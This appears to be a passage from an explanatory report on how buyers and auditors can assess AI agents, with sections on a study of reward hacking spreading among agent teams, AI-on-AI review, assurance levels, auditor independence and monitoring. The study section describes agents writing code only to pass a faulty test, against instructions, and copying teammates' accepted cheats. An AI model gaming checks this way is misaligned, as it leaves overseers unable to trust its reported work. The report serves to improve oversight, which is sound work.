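Assessors usually certify agents one at a time, but companies increasingly run them in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on whether cheating spreads among them. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. They could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

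| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A tester who examined these agents separately would have concluded that they rarely cheat. The last row also suggests that an auditor who catches a violation doesn't undo its influence. In another experiment, the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. This cut copying from 96% to 68%, but most agents still cheated.

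Some agents resisted, including Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times that it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. When the cheat had no label, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

Restarting agents may also work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. A company that finds a bad action should therefore probably delete it from the shared record and restart the agents that saw it, instead of just marking it as wrong.

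Vaid tested only programming and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this would happen among refund agents. A tester could find out by putting one improper refund, marked as approved, in a log that several agents share and counting how many copy it.

### How few agents outsiders have tested

Most agents have no public record of even a basic outside safety test. In the latest AI Agent Index, which covers information up to 31 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of 30 agents: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. According to the index's website, 13 of the agents have what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those have published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

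Evidence about the companies is much easier to find. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001. HubSpot, for example, lists SOC 2 for its Breeze agents and names the firm that penetration-tested the product, but does not publish the firm's methods or results.

The Index probably understates how much testing goes on. It relies mainly on public documents, and only four developers responded with substantive comments. It also leaves out specialised agents, such as those that only do legal work, and its cutoff came before the first reported AIUC-1 certificate. But a buyer comparing general-purpose agents at the end of 2025 would have found outside test results for very few of them.

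### AI answers for AI readers

Vendors have started to answer security questionnaires with AI, as Delve's client did, and tools such as Valid-AI-ted can read the answers. If both sides automate, a buyer could approve a vendor based on answers that no person has read.

The two systems may also overlook the same errors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for how often this happens. If each system misses an error with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 4% of errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, both miss 20%, so the second system catches no errors that the first missed.

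Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

A bigger weakness is that the reviewer sees only text. If the vendor's AI repeats a policy that nobody follows, the buyer's AI will still find the answer clear and consistent. AI reviewers can do much better when they see the work itself. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer that read the agents' code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A buyer's AI would likewise learn more from the payment system's settings than from a paragraph about them.

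Buyers can also check a few answers by hand. If 26 of a vendor's 260 answers are false, asking for proof of 20 chosen at random has about an 89% chance of exposing at least one. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar check for AI research, in which people explain their work to an independent auditor without help from AI. A buyer could ask one of the vendor's engineers to explain a handful of answers this way. Nobody seems to have tested this on questionnaires, but the check would take less than an hour.

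### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The auditor relies more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out serious deception by the company at the top level.

| Level | What the proposal says about it |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and a starting point for developers of advanced AI |
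| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers, with more access to private information and less reliance on their statements |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |

An assurance level would show a buyer how strong the auditor's evidence was, which a plain certificate doesn't. One auditor might have taken the vendor's word that its logs were complete, while another had direct access to them. But a high level wouldn't mean that the agent works well, since an auditor could establish very reliably that an agent makes a lot of mistakes.

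The higher levels would also be hard to apply to a refund agent. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AAL-2 requires an audit of at least several months with authority to interview staff, whereas AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The agent's vendor also can't give an auditor access to the company that made its model. The higher levels are better suited to the model company, and many agent vendors could then share its audit.

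There is still little evidence that broader assessments work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports trials of its method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, as well as interviews with six experts. The early results were encouraging, but neither trial involved an agent that spends a company's money.

### Grading an auditor's independence

Auditors' professional rules generally treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade it from 0 to 3 in three respects, and give the whole audit its lowest grade. An audit of the refund agent might look like this:

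| Question | Situation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | An outside firm that the vendor pays | 2 |
| Does the auditor depend on the same AI as the agent? | No; a person repeats the important checks | 3 |
| Who could have altered the evidence? | The vendor, which keeps the logs | 1 |

The audit gets a 1 because the logs are its weak point, and hiring a more prestigious firm would not change that. If the vendor stored the logs so that later changes were detectable, the third grade, and the whole audit, would rise to 2. A 3 would also require someone other than the vendor to choose and pay the auditor, the reform that worked in Gujarat.

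A tamper-proof record can still be incomplete. A log that covers refunds requested through the website but not by phone may be genuine and still mislead the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose that auditors state separately what each important record covers.

No one has tested whether the method finds more faults. The paper calculates that a conventional internal audit, using a second agent and ordinary logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumptions, such as that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's. The paper also acknowledges that if an audit is badly designed, a high grade would show only that its irrelevant findings are well supported.

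### Monitoring and incident reports

Continuous monitoring addresses more of these problems than the other remedies do, because it examines the agent the customer is actually using. It covers real requests and can detect unannounced changes.

Suppose a model update raises the refund agent's error rate from 0.1% to 1%. If the retailer checks 50 random refunds a day and investigates whenever it finds at least three errors in a week, it would have a 68% chance of noticing the change within the first week. It would get a false alarm only about once every three and a half years. Quarterly tests alone would usually take longer to detect the change.

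Many agents are hard to monitor. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions for only ten of the 30 agents. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only told users when they had reached a limit. The retailer also needs someone who can recognise a wrong refund. Monitoring won't reveal a very rare disaster until it happens, so the agent also needs limits on what it can do.

Incident reports let other companies learn from a failure. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a serious incident trigger a new review without waiting for the certificate's anniversary.

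Incident counts can mislead buyers who don't know how many actions each vendor's agents took. A vendor that reports ten incidents in ten million actions has a rate of one per million. A vendor that reports two in 100,000 has a rate of 20 per million, but looks safer if buyers compare only the counts. Vendors that look hard for failures will also report more of them. A certification scheme could reduce both problems by requiring every vendor to publish its number of actions and by having an outsider search a sample of the logs for incidents the vendor missed.
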